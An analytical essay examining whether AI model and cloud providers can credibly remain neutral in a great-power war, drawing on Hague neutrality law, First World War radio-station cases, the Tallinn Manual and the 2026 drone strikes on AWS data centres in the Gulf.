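# Can AI infrastructure providers credibly remain neutral during great-power conflict?

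## What would neutrality mean for a company that supplies AI?

An AI infrastructure provider is a company that supplies AI models or the computing power behind them. Model providers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train models and offer them to others, usually by remote access. Compute operators, such as Amazon and Microsoft, run the data centres and chips used to train models and answer users' requests. Google does both. These companies have customers worldwide, but the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power for the most advanced systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). A great-power conflict is a war, or a confrontation short of war, between major military powers such as the United States, China and Russia. In such a conflict, some of a provider's customers would be enemies of others, and some would be enemies of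 its own government. Neutrality for a company is a policy of not taking sides, whereas for a state it is a legal status with duties. Whether any of that law applies to companies is a separate question.

Technology companies were claiming neutrality before AI became a strategic matter. Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017) called on the industry to become a "neutral Digital Switzerland" that would protect customers everywhere and never help attack them. In *Digital Switzerlands* (2019), the legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr interprets the companies' position as a commitment to do for the US government only what they would do for every government. They had a commercial reason to take this position, since much of their revenue came from abroad. In 2017, Alphabet, Google's parent, earned 47% of its revenue in the United States, and Apple earned 36.8%. But the comparison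 with Switzerland is limited, because the companies have no territory or sovereignty, the public associates them with the United States, and governments can compel them wherever they operate.

AI has made a claim of neutrality harder to sustain. Davutoğlu, in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, argues that neutrality depends on distance from security agencies, and that this distance is shrinking as those agencies test and buy the leading models and as chip controls restrict the industry's growth along national lines. Davutoğlu is describing a peacetime trend, but a provider's behavior in a war would depend on more specific factors, starting with what it can withhold.

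### The chain of AI supply

Governments and companies hold different powers over the supply of AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), governments can restrict exports and cloud access, screen investments and impose sanctions (legal bans on dealing with named states, companies or people). Companies decide who gets scarce capacity and on what licence terms, and which customers and countries to support.

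The chain begins with chips, whose production a handful of firms dominate. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) names the main ones: ASML in the Netherlands for the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan for manufacture and packaging, a few Korean and US firms for memory, and Nvidia for the leading AI processors. A government can cut off a buyer with an export control, a law requiring a licence before goods, software or technology pass to foreign countries or persons. The United States has tightened such controls on advanced chips for China since October 2022. They work slowly on buyers who already have chips, because installed processors keep working after shipments stop. Chip factories are more vulnerable to a cutoff. The Bangkok Post's May 2024 report *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready* cites unnamed sources who said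 that ASML can remotely shut down its most advanced machines at TSMC, and that those machines would soon stop without its spare parts. Both companies declined to comment.

The chips go into data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of them. Few AI developers can afford to build at that scale, so many rent. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google as examples. A compute operator can therefore cut off a model provider's computing, which also cuts off all of the provider's customers. The state where the data centre stands can also order it to close or cut its electricity, and either the operator or the state could act within hours.

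Most customers rent computing time over the network (a "cloud service") rather than a building, and their contract sets out when the provider can cut them off. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, publishes a standard customer agreement, last updated in June 2026. It lets AWS suspend a customer immediately upon notice if, for example, the customer's use creates a security risk or exposes anyone to liability. AWS may end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, and at once to comply with "the law or requests of governmental entities", so a government request is enough without a binding order. A customer terminated on 30 days' notice has 30 further days to retrieve its data, but the agreement does not promise this period to a customer dropped at a government's request. A defence ministry would probably negotiate better terms.

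A provider can cut off access to a model even faster, because the model runs on machines the provider controls or rents, and it can refuse the customer's next request. On 12 June 2026, in peacetime, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from domestic ones in time, so it disabled the models for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. In *The Illusion of Sovereignty*, Andreichyn and Demediuk (2026) see this kind of control as what is really new about digital supply in war, because a digital supplier can revoke a capability in the middle of an operation, whereas an arms maker can only refuse the next delivery.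 Their concern draws on experience, since Demediuk helped to coordinate Ukraine's cyber defence.

Open weights are the exception. They are a model's trained parameters, published so that anyone can copy and run the model, and nobody can recall the copies. US controls limit the hardware China can build, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes, but they do not stop Chinese open-weight models from spreading worldwide. Users of these models still depend on the developer for new versions, which it can keep private, and they need somewhere to run the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most of its users will need somebody's data centre.

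### Four policies under one name

A provider that announces its neutrality could have any of four policies in mind.

Neutrality might mean supplying nobody at war. The Chinese drone maker DJI tried this when it suspended business in both Russia and Ukraine. Yet Ulrike Franke recounts in Engelsberg Ideas' *How companies go to war* that both armies kept flying its drones, in the hundreds of thousands, with altered software. A cloud company could enforce its withdrawal much better, because drones can change hands after they are sold, while a cloud service works only as long as the company provides it.

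Neutrality might mean impartiality, which is applying the same rule of service or refusal to every belligerent (a state that is a party to the armed conflict). Scott Charney, then a Microsoft vice president, expressed this idea in a remark that Eichensehr quotes: when one country attacks another, for Microsoft "that's one customer attacking another customer", and either might ask for help.

Neutrality might mean supplying only civilians. The provider would keep serving hospitals and households on every side and refuse any work that supports the fighting, whoever orders it. To apply that rule, it would need to know how customers use its computing, and a compute operator sees little of that. Heim and colleagues conclude that operators can probably tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and can measure how much computing the job takes. To learn more, they would need the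 customer's code and data. An army's freight schedule would look much like a supermarket's.

Neutrality might also mean having no military customers. A provider can check this easily, because it only needs to look at who signed the contract, and it can apply the same rule in peace and war. But the rule would still allow it to serve a private contractor that works for an army.

Microsoft's 2017 pledge fits none of these exactly. It permitted defence but not attack, so Microsoft could protect a navy's email from intruders, whereas a provider with no military customers would not handle that email.

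### The same data centre in a war over Taiwan

Suppose China invades Taiwan and the United States fights on Taiwan's side. A US cloud company has data centres in Singapore, which stays out of the war. Its customers there include a US Navy supply office, a Chinese shipping line that has begun to carry army freight alongside consumer goods, a hospital in Taipei, and Taiwan's tax authority, which moved its records abroad for safety.

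| Policy | US Navy supply office | Chinese shipping line | Taiwan's tax authority | Taipei hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying nobody at war | End service | End service | End service | End service |
| Supplying everybody on equal terms | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Supplying civilians only | End service | End the army work, if the company can find it | Continue, though taxes also pay for the war | Continue |
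| No military customers | End service | Continue | Continue | Continue |

Refusing to supply any belligerent is the least practicable policy, though it looks like the purest. The United States is a belligerent in this example, so the company would have to abandon its home market. Withdrawing from both sides would also hurt Taiwan more than China. China has large compute operators of its own, including Alibaba and Tencent, while Taiwan's tax authority moved its records to a US company to protect them from attack.

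Offering both sides equal terms has the opposite difficulty. If the US Navy has an account, the Chinese navy may ask for one, and the company must either agree or close both. Its home state, whose law governs its headquarters and so most of its staff and assets, would be very unlikely to let it sell computing power to an enemy navy. The company would have the same home state even if it put its servers in Singapore.

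"No military customers" seems the easiest of the four for a company to keep. But Beijing would see only a US firm's announcement. It could not inspect the company's data centres in Virginia to check whether they were running anything for the Pentagon.

### Why a belligerent would believe it

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic of this problem for bargaining in general in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). In his central example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. His word alone proves nothing, but he can make an enforceable bet with an outsider that he must forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can believe his claim because the bet has made it true. A credible commitment is a promise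 that others believe because the person who made it either cannot break it or would lose too much by doing so.

Promises between business partners rest on the same idea. Schelling points out that a corporation's "right" to be sued, though it sounds like a burden, gives it the power to make promises, since nobody would lend to a company that no court could hold to its debts. He is equally interested in how commitments fail. The seller might pay the outsider to cancel the bet, or the other side may be unable to observe whether the promisor has kept his word. Any loophole the other side can see also weakens a commitment.

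A provider's promise of neutrality therefore depends on four conditions. Its owners and managers must still prefer neutrality to joining a side once the war has begun. The law must allow the company to stay neutral, because a government that can order it to break its promise is like Schelling's outsider, who can cancel the bet. Its systems must be able to carry out the policy; Anthropic's trouble in telling foreign users from domestic ones shows that a clear rule can be impossible to apply by the deadline. Finally, each belligerent must believe the promise and respect it. Respect is a requirement beyond those in Schelling's house sale, because a belligerent might be sure that a data centre is neutral and still think it worth seizing.

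A provider needs all four, and a failure in one undermines the others. If a customer knows that the home state can order a cut-off, the company's sincerity offers little reassurance. Woodward and Rogoyski offer satellite navigation as a precedent. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe did so despite being allied with the United States. Even governments that did not expect a cut-off had reason to build an alternative, because the risk multiplied by the damage outweighed the price.

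Woodward and Rogoyski think the problem is worse for AI, because private firms answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to a government. That seems only partly right, because a company with large foreign revenues has a motive, which the operators of GPS never had, to keep its commitments to foreign customers. But that motive doesn't limit what its home government can order it to do.

### Three levels of conflict

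No great powers have fought each other directly since cloud computing began, so all the evidence comes from lesser conflicts. The mildest level of conflict is sanctions and rivalry, where governments use licences and bans but their armed forces don't fight each other. The chip controls and the order to Anthropic are examples. The next level is a war in which a great power backs one side without joining the fighting, as the United States has done in Ukraine's war with Russia. The highest level is direct war between great powers.

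Some of what happened at the lower levels should carry over well. If a provider can disable a model for the whole world in peacetime, it can do so in wartime. Evidence about what companies would choose to do carries over much less. At least 18 US technology companies helped Ukraine after the 2022 invasion, mostly without payment, but none of them depended on Russia for revenue, supply chains or research (Bresnick 2025, *Big Tech in Taiwan*). Eight of the 18 have extensive economic links with China, according to *Key Takeaways for “Which Ties Will Bind?”* from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Bresnick works. Four of those eight, Tesla, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, are far more vulnerable to Chinese pressure than they were to Russian. The ten companies without extensive links to China may have little to lose by backing Taiwan.

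The exposed companies would not necessarily stay neutral. Bresnick notes that reputation, public pressure and corporate values also count in such decisions. Both studies start from companies that had already chosen a side in Ukraine, so they provide little evidence about those that stayed out.

Taiwan's government has reportedly avoided contracting for Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, because of Musk's business ties to China. It has signed with the European operator Eutelsat instead.

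Two other differences would remain even if no provider had any Chinese customers. First, the United States was not a belligerent in Ukraine, so its companies were free to decide how much to help. In a direct war, its own forces would be under fire, and it would have far more reason to give those companies orders. Second, Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced chips. The war in Ukraine did not affect that supply, but a war over Taiwan could stop it in the first days. A provider that had promised equal service to everybody would then have to ration the machines it already owned, and its home state would probably come first.

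## Does international law recognise a neutral company?

Neutrality in law belongs to states, so a company gains no legal protection by declaring itself neutral. International law does have some rules for companies in neutral countries, and most of them come from two treaties signed at The Hague in 1907. The one on land war, Hague Convention V, is published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907). The convention's preamble left the full legal position of "neutral individuals" to be settled later, and no general treaty has followed.

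A neutral state must not help either side. Article 6 of Hague Convention XIII, the companion treaty on naval war, bars it from supplying a belligerent with "war material of any kind whatever", directly or indirectly. The legal scholar Cherry Tang argues in *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective* (2026) that this rule also covers land war. A neutral state must also keep belligerents from using its territory to move troops or munitions, to recruit, or to set up radio stations for their forces. If it restricts trade or communications, it must apply the restrictions equally to both sides. In return, belligerents must respect its territory.

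### What the 1907 rules ask of companies

Under Article 7 of Convention V, a neutral state need not stop exports of arms, or of anything else useful to an army, to either belligerent. A private manufacturer can therefore sell shells to one army without ending its government's neutrality, although the government could not lawfully send shells itself. Under Article 8, a neutral state also need not restrict the belligerents' use of telegraph cables, telephone cables or wireless equipment, whether the state or a company owns them.

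Under Article 9, a state that does restrict any of this must treat both belligerents alike, and must see that companies owning cables or wireless equipment observe "the same obligation". A telegraph company that turns away one side should therefore turn away the other. This is the nearest the Convention comes to requiring neutrality of a company, and it resembles the policy of serving everybody on equal terms. But the article doesn't mention arms exporters, so a rifle maker may sell to one side only. It also places the duty on the state, which has to supervise the company.

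Articles 16 to 18 cover persons, and count the nationals of a state outside the war as neutrals. Neutrals lose that standing if they commit hostile acts against a belligerent or act in favour of one, most obviously by enlisting. The injured side may then treat them no more harshly than it would treat an enemy national for the same act. Neutrals can serve in "police or civil administration" without losing their standing. They can also furnish supplies or loans to a belligerent, as long as neither the supplier nor the goods come from territory that the other side owns or occupies.

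The drafters plainly had individuals in mind, so applying these articles to a corporation requires a somewhat loose reading. If they do apply, a Brazilian cloud company that hosted a belligerent's tax records would fit the exception for civil administration. A company that ran a targeting model for the same belligerent's army would have to argue that it was furnishing a supply, because the exception for services doesn't cover services to armies.

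In a war between the United States and China, the largest providers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba, would be nationals of a belligerent state. They could not claim neutrality under Article 16, however evenly they treated their customers. The law of neutrality can help only companies from states outside the war and, in some circumstances, data centres in those states.

### The stations at Sayville and Tuckerton

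The United States tested these rules on foreign-owned infrastructure when it was neutral in the First World War. The German firm Telefunken owned part of the company that ran a powerful radio station at Sayville, New York, and another German firm owned one at Tuckerton, New Jersey. Britain had cut Germany's cables early in the war, so these stations were Germany's only independent link with America.

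President Wilson's order of 5 August 1914, printed in the trade magazine The Wireless Age as *Wilson's Proclamation* (1914), prohibited radio stations from handling messages "of an unneutral nature". Secretary of State William Jennings Bryan then proposed interim terms that would let the Sayville station send messages in cipher if an American official learned their contents in confidence (Bryan, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Germany (Gerard)*, 1914).

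Germany objected to further control, and the American ambassador relayed its reasons in a telegram, *The Ambassador in Germany (Gerard) to the Secretary of State* (Gerard, 1914). The German government said that it had no connection with either station and did not use them to reach its forces. It argued that Article 3 of the Convention, which forbids belligerents to set up military radio stations on neutral soil, did not apply because no belligerent had built these stations and they were open to the public. It also argued that the Convention was not in force for this war, because under Article 20 it applies only if all the belligerents are parties, and Britain had not ratified it.

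The United States took over Tuckerton anyway. The Navy's operating rules, set out in the State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Diplomatic Representatives of Foreign Governments* (1914), required the key to every code and an English translation of every foreign-language message. A censor had to countersign each message and could reword it first. Only American citizens could work there. The station still handled 13,789 paid messages between late October 1914 and June 1915, according to *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963). It exchanged traffic with only one station, which was in Germany.

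Sayville's owners kept the station, under censorship, until the Navy took it over in July 1915. In June the British Embassy had complained that the company had put up 500-foot towers and a 100-kilowatt transmitter, using German machinery shipped since the war began, and that German officers had come over to supervise the work. The embassy relied on Article 3 of the Convention, which Britain had not ratified ten months earlier. Howeth dates the takeover to 9 July, and QST's *Wireless Censorship* (1917) dates it to 8 July. A footnote to the embassy's memorandum puts it in early August, but that is almost certainly wrong, since a New Zealand newspaper, the Stratford Evening Post, reported it on 9 July in *The Sayville Wireless* (1915).

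Germany's reading of Article 3 was defensible, and Article 8 would have allowed Washington to leave both stations alone. But Article 8 leaves that choice to the neutral state and gives the company no right. Washington took over both stations even though they were open to the public on equal terms.

American ownership did not guarantee freedom from government interference either. In September 1914 the American Marconi company's station at Siasconsett, Massachusetts, forwarded a request for supplies from the British cruiser *Suffolk* without showing it to the censor. In a letter printed in *The Wireless Age* (1914), the company argued that international radio conventions obliged it to pass on a message received in the ordinary course of business. It sued to stop the Navy from interfering, but the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. The Navy shut the station for almost four months.

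The government did not censor the cables, however, and German sympathisers complained that this favoured the Allies. In *Letter from William Jennings Bryan to the Chairman of the Senate Committee*, Bryan (1915) answered that a belligerent could cut a cable itself but could not interrupt a radio signal. More importantly, a radio station could direct warships at sea, which would turn neutral territory into a naval base, while a cable could not reach a ship. He therefore distinguished the two by their military use, although both carried messages.

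Bryan defended private arms sales in the same letter. He argued that American markets were open to every belligerent and that only the Allies could collect the goods because they had the stronger navy. Banning the trade to offset that advantage would itself have been partial, in his view. His position fits Article 7, but it shows how little legal impartiality may help the weaker side. An AI provider could likewise offer both armies the same contract even after one had lost the cables it needed to use the service.

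### Carrying a message and running a model

The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), a non-binding restatement by a group of legal experts, is the fullest attempt to apply neutrality law to computers. It defines neutral cyber infrastructure mainly by location. Public or private equipment in neutral territory qualifies, including civilian equipment owned by a belligerent's nationals. Equipment with the nationality of a neutral state also qualifies if it is outside belligerent territory. If the United States went to war over Taiwan and Singapore stayed neutral, a US company's data centre in Singapore would therefore count as neutral infrastructure, although the company would not be a neutral person.

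Whether equipment counts as neutral depends on how belligerents use it. *Neutrality* collects governments' views on the subject. It is published by the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), the NATO-accredited centre in Estonia that hosted the Tallinn project. The Czech government holds that infrastructure in neutral territory is neutral whoever owns it, as long as the belligerents don't use it to exercise their "belligerent rights", which roughly means to fight.

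There is broad support for letting belligerents' data cross a neutral country's networks. Austria, France and the Czech Republic accept this, at least where the traffic does no harm in that country, and the United States generally regards the use of public communications infrastructure as lawful. France even accepts the routing of a cyberattack, because it reads the old ban on transit as covering only the physical movement of troops or convoys. Denmark is stricter, assuming in its military manual that belligerents may not use infrastructure in a neutral state for acts of war. Israel doubts whether the rules on neutral territory apply to cyberspace at all.

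Governments are less permissive about computers that do more than relay data. France says a neutral state must prevent belligerents from using its digital infrastructure but need not stop them from communicating. The Czech Republic would forbid any military use of infrastructure on neutral territory, except for open public networks such as the internet. None of the positions that CCDCOE quotes mentions AI models.

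Suppose an officer sends drone footage to a model in a neutral country and receives a ranked list of targets. Sending the footage and returning the list resemble telegraph traffic, but ranking the targets does not, because the data centre produces something that nobody sent. Under the French distinction, Article 8 would probably cover the two transmissions but not the ranking. The provider's best reply is that it rents computing to the public, just as a telegraph office sells telegrams. That is close to Germany's argument about Sayville, though the Czech exception gives it some support.

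The classification would change what the company may do as well as what the state must do. If the 1907 rules extend to AI by analogy, they lead to four different results:

| The service counts as | The neutral state | The company |
|---|---|---|
| A message (Articles 8 and 9) | May allow it; any restriction must cover both sides | Should not turn away one side only |
| A private export (Articles 7 and 9) | May allow it; any restriction must cover both sides | May choose its customers |
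| A military operation from neutral territory (Article 5) | Must stop it | Loses that business |
| War material from the state (Convention XIII, Article 6) | Must not supply it, even indirectly | Cannot act as the state's channel |

A model provider might therefore escape a restriction by changing where its model runs. Selling a belligerent's army a copy of a targeting model to run in its own country resembles a private export. But if the army uses the model remotely, on chips in the neutral country, the work resembles an operation from neutral territory, which the neutral country must stop.

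Lawyers have already had a similar dispute over malicious code. Tang reports that most of the Tallinn experts would treat the data packets that make up a cyber weapon as the weapon itself. Jeffrey Biller and the Tallinn project's director, Michael Schmitt, disagree in a 2019 article. They compare malware to a communication, partly because its sender may not control its route and partly because a neutral state could hardly pick out the packets in transit. Tang replies that the difficulty of enforcing a rule does not change what it covers.

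Biller and Schmitt's practical argument is weaker for a hosted model, which runs in a known building for a customer with an account. The operator may still not know what the customer is doing. Austria limits a neutral state's duty to activities the state knew or should have known about, arguing that a broader duty would require excessive monitoring.

Tang would ask what effect an item has on the war instead of comparing it with telegraphs. Under this test, intelligence and malicious code would generally count as war material, and Tang lists AI tools for drone targeting and military logistics among the things that could help a belligerent fight. Some of the evidence for the test is weak. Tang relies on French and British contraband lists from 1939–40, which included communications equipment and maps. A belligerent claims the right to intercept contraband, but Article 7 lets private firms in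 neutral countries sell it. Bryan also admitted that the United States had favoured short lists when neutral and long ones when at war.

Tang also cites Switzerland's War Material Act, but its definition of war material seems to support the opposite conclusion. It covers equipment specifically designed or modified for combat and not generally used by civilians. A model adapted to pick targets might meet that definition, but a general-purpose chatbot would not, even if an army used it to plan an offensive.

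### When the state answers for its companies

Article 7 protects a state that leaves private trade alone. Tang argues that this protection ends when the state takes an active part in the trade, because Article 6 of Convention XIII also forbids "indirect" supply. Political approval alone does not count as taking an active part, but involvement only slightly beyond approval does.

Tang applies this to Microsoft, which warned Ukraine about Russian cyberattacks with the US government's endorsement and support. Tang concludes that the government's part probably breached neutrality law. Microsoft would not be in breach, because neutrality law does not bind it. This is a demanding standard, and Tang accepts that the United States could probably justify the help on other grounds.

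If that reading is right, peacetime export controls create a problem that the drafters of Article 7 did not face. A state that has licensed a sale of chips or model access can no longer say that it merely left the trade alone. Tang doesn't think licensing alone makes a state partial, but warns that knowingly approving military sales to a belligerent might.

Robert Kolb and Richard Hyde, in a 2008 textbook that Tang quotes, say that neutral states usually continue to trade on the same basis as before the war, and may keep some existing differences in how they trade with each belligerent. A state with an old ban on chip exports to China would therefore have a better claim to neutrality than one that introduced the ban after the fighting began. However, Kolb and Hyde do not accept extreme imbalances if the disadvantaged side has no chance to trade on equal terms.

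Space law connects a company more closely to its state. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty (1967) makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those companies. This does not mean that every military use of a private satellite breaches neutrality, because the treaty assigns responsibility for an activity without determining whether it is wrongful under neutrality law. Switzerland considers data sent through satellites to be outside the scope of neutrality law. No comparable treaty makes a state responsible for everything its companies do in data centres on the ground.

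If a neutral state fails to stop a belligerent from operating on its territory, the opposing state may be entitled to use force against the equipment used there, within the limits of the UN Charter, according to CCDCOE. Tang believes the Charter rules this out and leaves that state with protests, lawsuits and non-violent countermeasures. A company in the neutral state would want to know which view the belligerents hold. The separate rules on attacking data centres would also matter.

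### May a neutral state favour the victim?

States could lawfully go to war when they signed the 1907 treaties, so the treaties do not distinguish an aggressor from its victim. The UN Charter of 1945 banned the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Lawyers have disagreed since then about whether a state that stays out of a war must still treat both sides alike.

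Tang defends the strict view that neutrality binds every state that is not fighting, whoever started the war. A second school holds that a state may decline neutrality and arm the victim without joining the war. Supporters of "qualified neutrality" hold that a state can remain neutral and still favour the victim when the aggression is clear. Schmitt and Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg took this position on Ukraine in 2022. It is especially appealing when a veto has stopped the Security Council from acting.

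Tang argues that a state can obey the Charter and stay neutral, because the Charter forbids states to use force but does not regulate help that falls short of force or oblige anybody to help a victim. State practice is also inconclusive. Many Western governments sent weapons to Ukraine, but they cited its right to self-defence and did not clearly claim that neutrality law had changed. Most of Africa, Central America and Asia remained strictly neutral. Austria, Ireland and Malta abstained on EU funding for lethal aid because of their neutrality.

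The moral case against equal treatment is strong, because equal treatment can leave a victim without the means to resist an invader. Rebecca Ingber adds that uncertainty about neutrality may discourage states from lawfully helping a victim, or give an aggressor a pretext for attacking those that do. Tang replies that Ukraine is an unusually clear case, and that in most wars both sides claim to be the victim and outside powers would arm the one they preferred.

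Strict and qualified neutrality are closer than they first appear. Tang would let states help a victim when the victim's opponent has violated one of international law's most basic rules, which are usually taken to include the ban on aggression. The help would count as a "countermeasure", a normally unlawful act that answers another state's wrong. A government could therefore arm a victim of aggression under either theory, though Tang would require it to justify the departure from neutrality and keep the help proportionate.

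The choice of theory determines how far an AI provider's government may favour one side without joining the war. The United States, home to many of the largest providers, still endorses qualified neutrality in its military manual. It can therefore stay out of a war and still claim a legal basis for encouraging those providers to serve only the side it regards as the victim.

A great-power war would make the disagreement harder to resolve. A binding Security Council decision would override neutrality, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto one. Taiwan is a further complication because Beijing regards it as part of China and could call an invasion an internal matter, and Tang believes that neutrality law does not apply to civil wars. If American forces joined the fighting, it would become a war between two states, and neutrality law would apply to everyone outside it. A provider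 in Singapore would then have to follow Singapore's judgement about who the aggressor was and whether that mattered, even if it had promised its customers equal treatment.

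## When may a data centre or its staff be attacked?

The law of armed conflict protects a civilian data centre whether or not its owner is neutral, but the building loses that protection if an army uses it to fight. Lawyers had rarely applied these rules to commercial data centres before March 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Persian Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's institute for disarmament research (UNIDIR), describes this as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting such sites. The war was regional, but the United States was a belligerent in it.

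### The strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by launching drones and missiles at neighbouring states, including some that host American bases. On 1 March its Shahed 136 drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Soon afterwards a drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. It is unclear whether that drone missed the data centre or was aimed at something else.

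AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). The company divides each region into at least three groups of data centres, called availability zones, so that the others can take over if one fails. The strikes took two of the three UAE zones offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. People across the Gulf lost access to banking, payments, delivery apps and business software.

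Iran's Fars News Agency said that the Bahrain attack was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. AWS declined to comment on the claim. Taken literally, the statement suggests that Iran attacked before it had established what the centres did.

No public evidence shows that any army was using the three sites. The US government generally requires its cloud contractors to keep government data in the United States or on US military premises, unless an official authorises an exception. According to Just Security, if an army did use the Gulf sites, it was probably to run AI rather than store data, because a nearby data centre returns answers faster.

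On 5 March US and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran. On 11 March an outlet linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE that Iran intended to strike. The sites belonged to Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Google, Nvidia and Oracle, according to *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

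The Guards went further on 31 March, naming 18 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, the Emirati AI company G42, JP Morgan and Boeing, and threatening to hit one of their facilities for every further assassination in Iran. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* reports that the Guards told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces at once. Russia had earlier made a similar threat against commercial satellites such as Starlink's.

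Amazon was not among the 18, but its Bahrain operation was reportedly hit the next day. The Guards said they carried out that strike and another on an Oracle data centre in Dubai (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres in Dubai*, 2026). Dubai's government called the reports about Oracle "fake news" (Ata and Hilotin, *Dubai denies reports of an IRGC 'attack' on an Oracle data centre*).

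AWS's Bahrain region went completely offline in April. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, often using backups. AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its system of spare capacity was designed to withstand.

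### The two-part test

An army may attack a building only if it is a military objective, meaning an object that contributes to military action and whose loss gives a definite military advantage. The definition comes from Article 52(2) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the Protocol, but the definition binds them as customary law.

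The attacker must first establish that the building makes an "effective contribution" to military action through its nature, location, use or purpose. For a commercial data centre, the criteria that usually matter are use (what the building is doing now) and purpose (what it will do later). The threshold is fairly low, though lawyers disagree about how close to the fighting the contribution must be. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's law of war manual says the contribution need not be direct or proximate, while a study group of the International Law Association requires "a proximate nexus between the object and the fighting".

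The attacker must then expect destroying, capturing or disabling the building to bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A hypothetical advantage is not enough. If the army has copies of its data in other data centres, the advantage may still exist, but the attacker must weigh a smaller advantage against the harm to civilians.

An attacker must apply both parts of the test before the attack. Under the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt must treat the building as civilian, so a strike meant to discover what a data centre does would be unlawful. Just Security suggests that Iran's real reason for striking was probably that it thought an army might be using the sites. If so, the legality of the strikes would depend partly on how uncertain Iran was.

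Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, conclude that the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes. Just Security declines to give a verdict because too little information is public. That caution seems right because Iran may have had unpublished intelligence, although Iran's stated reason for the strikes suggests that it didn't know what the buildings were used for.

The test applies to each building separately, so a provider's contract with an army does not by itself make its data centres targets. The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, but a data centre owned by one of these companies may be attacked only if that building is serving the military or is expected to. A contract that commits a specific site to military work may be evidence of future use.

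A declaration of neutrality doesn't determine whether a data centre may be attacked either, because the owner's intentions are not part of the definition of a military objective. A compute operator might refuse every military customer and still lose a building's protection because a private contractor was running an army's targeting software there. A data centre full of supermarket records stays protected even if its owner is the Pentagon's largest supplier.

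Announcements can still provide useful evidence. In *In the Line of Fire* (2026), Hickey, Glick and colleagues advise companies to publicise the civilian nature of their sites and the harm an attack would cause. An attacker given this information has less excuse for ignoring it, but may suspect it is false.

### Files, targeting and training

A data centre that holds only the personnel files of civilian officials with no connection to military capabilities makes no effective contribution to military action. Just Security gives the example of park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers.

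Soldiers' pay records are a harder case. The 11 March strike in Tehran hit a data centre that was linked to Bank Sepah and held salary data for the Revolutionary Guards and the regular army. It disrupted military pay, and the bank's online services also failed, according to CSIS. An army has to pay its soldiers, but it can still launch missiles when salaries are late. The Pentagon manual's broad reading might cover the payroll, but this is much more doubtful under the International Law Association's test. The attacker would also have to show that interrupting pay offered a definite military advantage.

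A data centre that runs a targeting model is a much easier case. If the model sorts drone footage and identifies possible targets for current operations, it contributes to military action, and destroying the data centre would disrupt those operations.

The third case is a data centre that trained the targeting model before the war and now does only civilian work. The army already has a copy of the model, so destroying the data centre would not take it away. According to Just Security, past training alone does not make the building a military objective.

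The site could soon lose that protection if the developer planned to retrain or update the military model there. Owning chips capable of that work doesn't amount to planning it, but an enemy may struggle to tell the difference from outside.

### Buildings with civilian and military customers

Most commercial data centres serve many customers. If a hospital's records and an army's targeting model are in the same building, the building can be a military objective. Even then, the attacker must respect proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Governments disagree about whether the hospital's servers count as civilian objects in these assessments.

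The United States and Israel regard the whole building as a military objective, at least if an attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest. On this view, the attacker need not count damage to the hospital's servers as civilian harm, but must still count injuries to civilians inside and damage to civilian buildings nearby.

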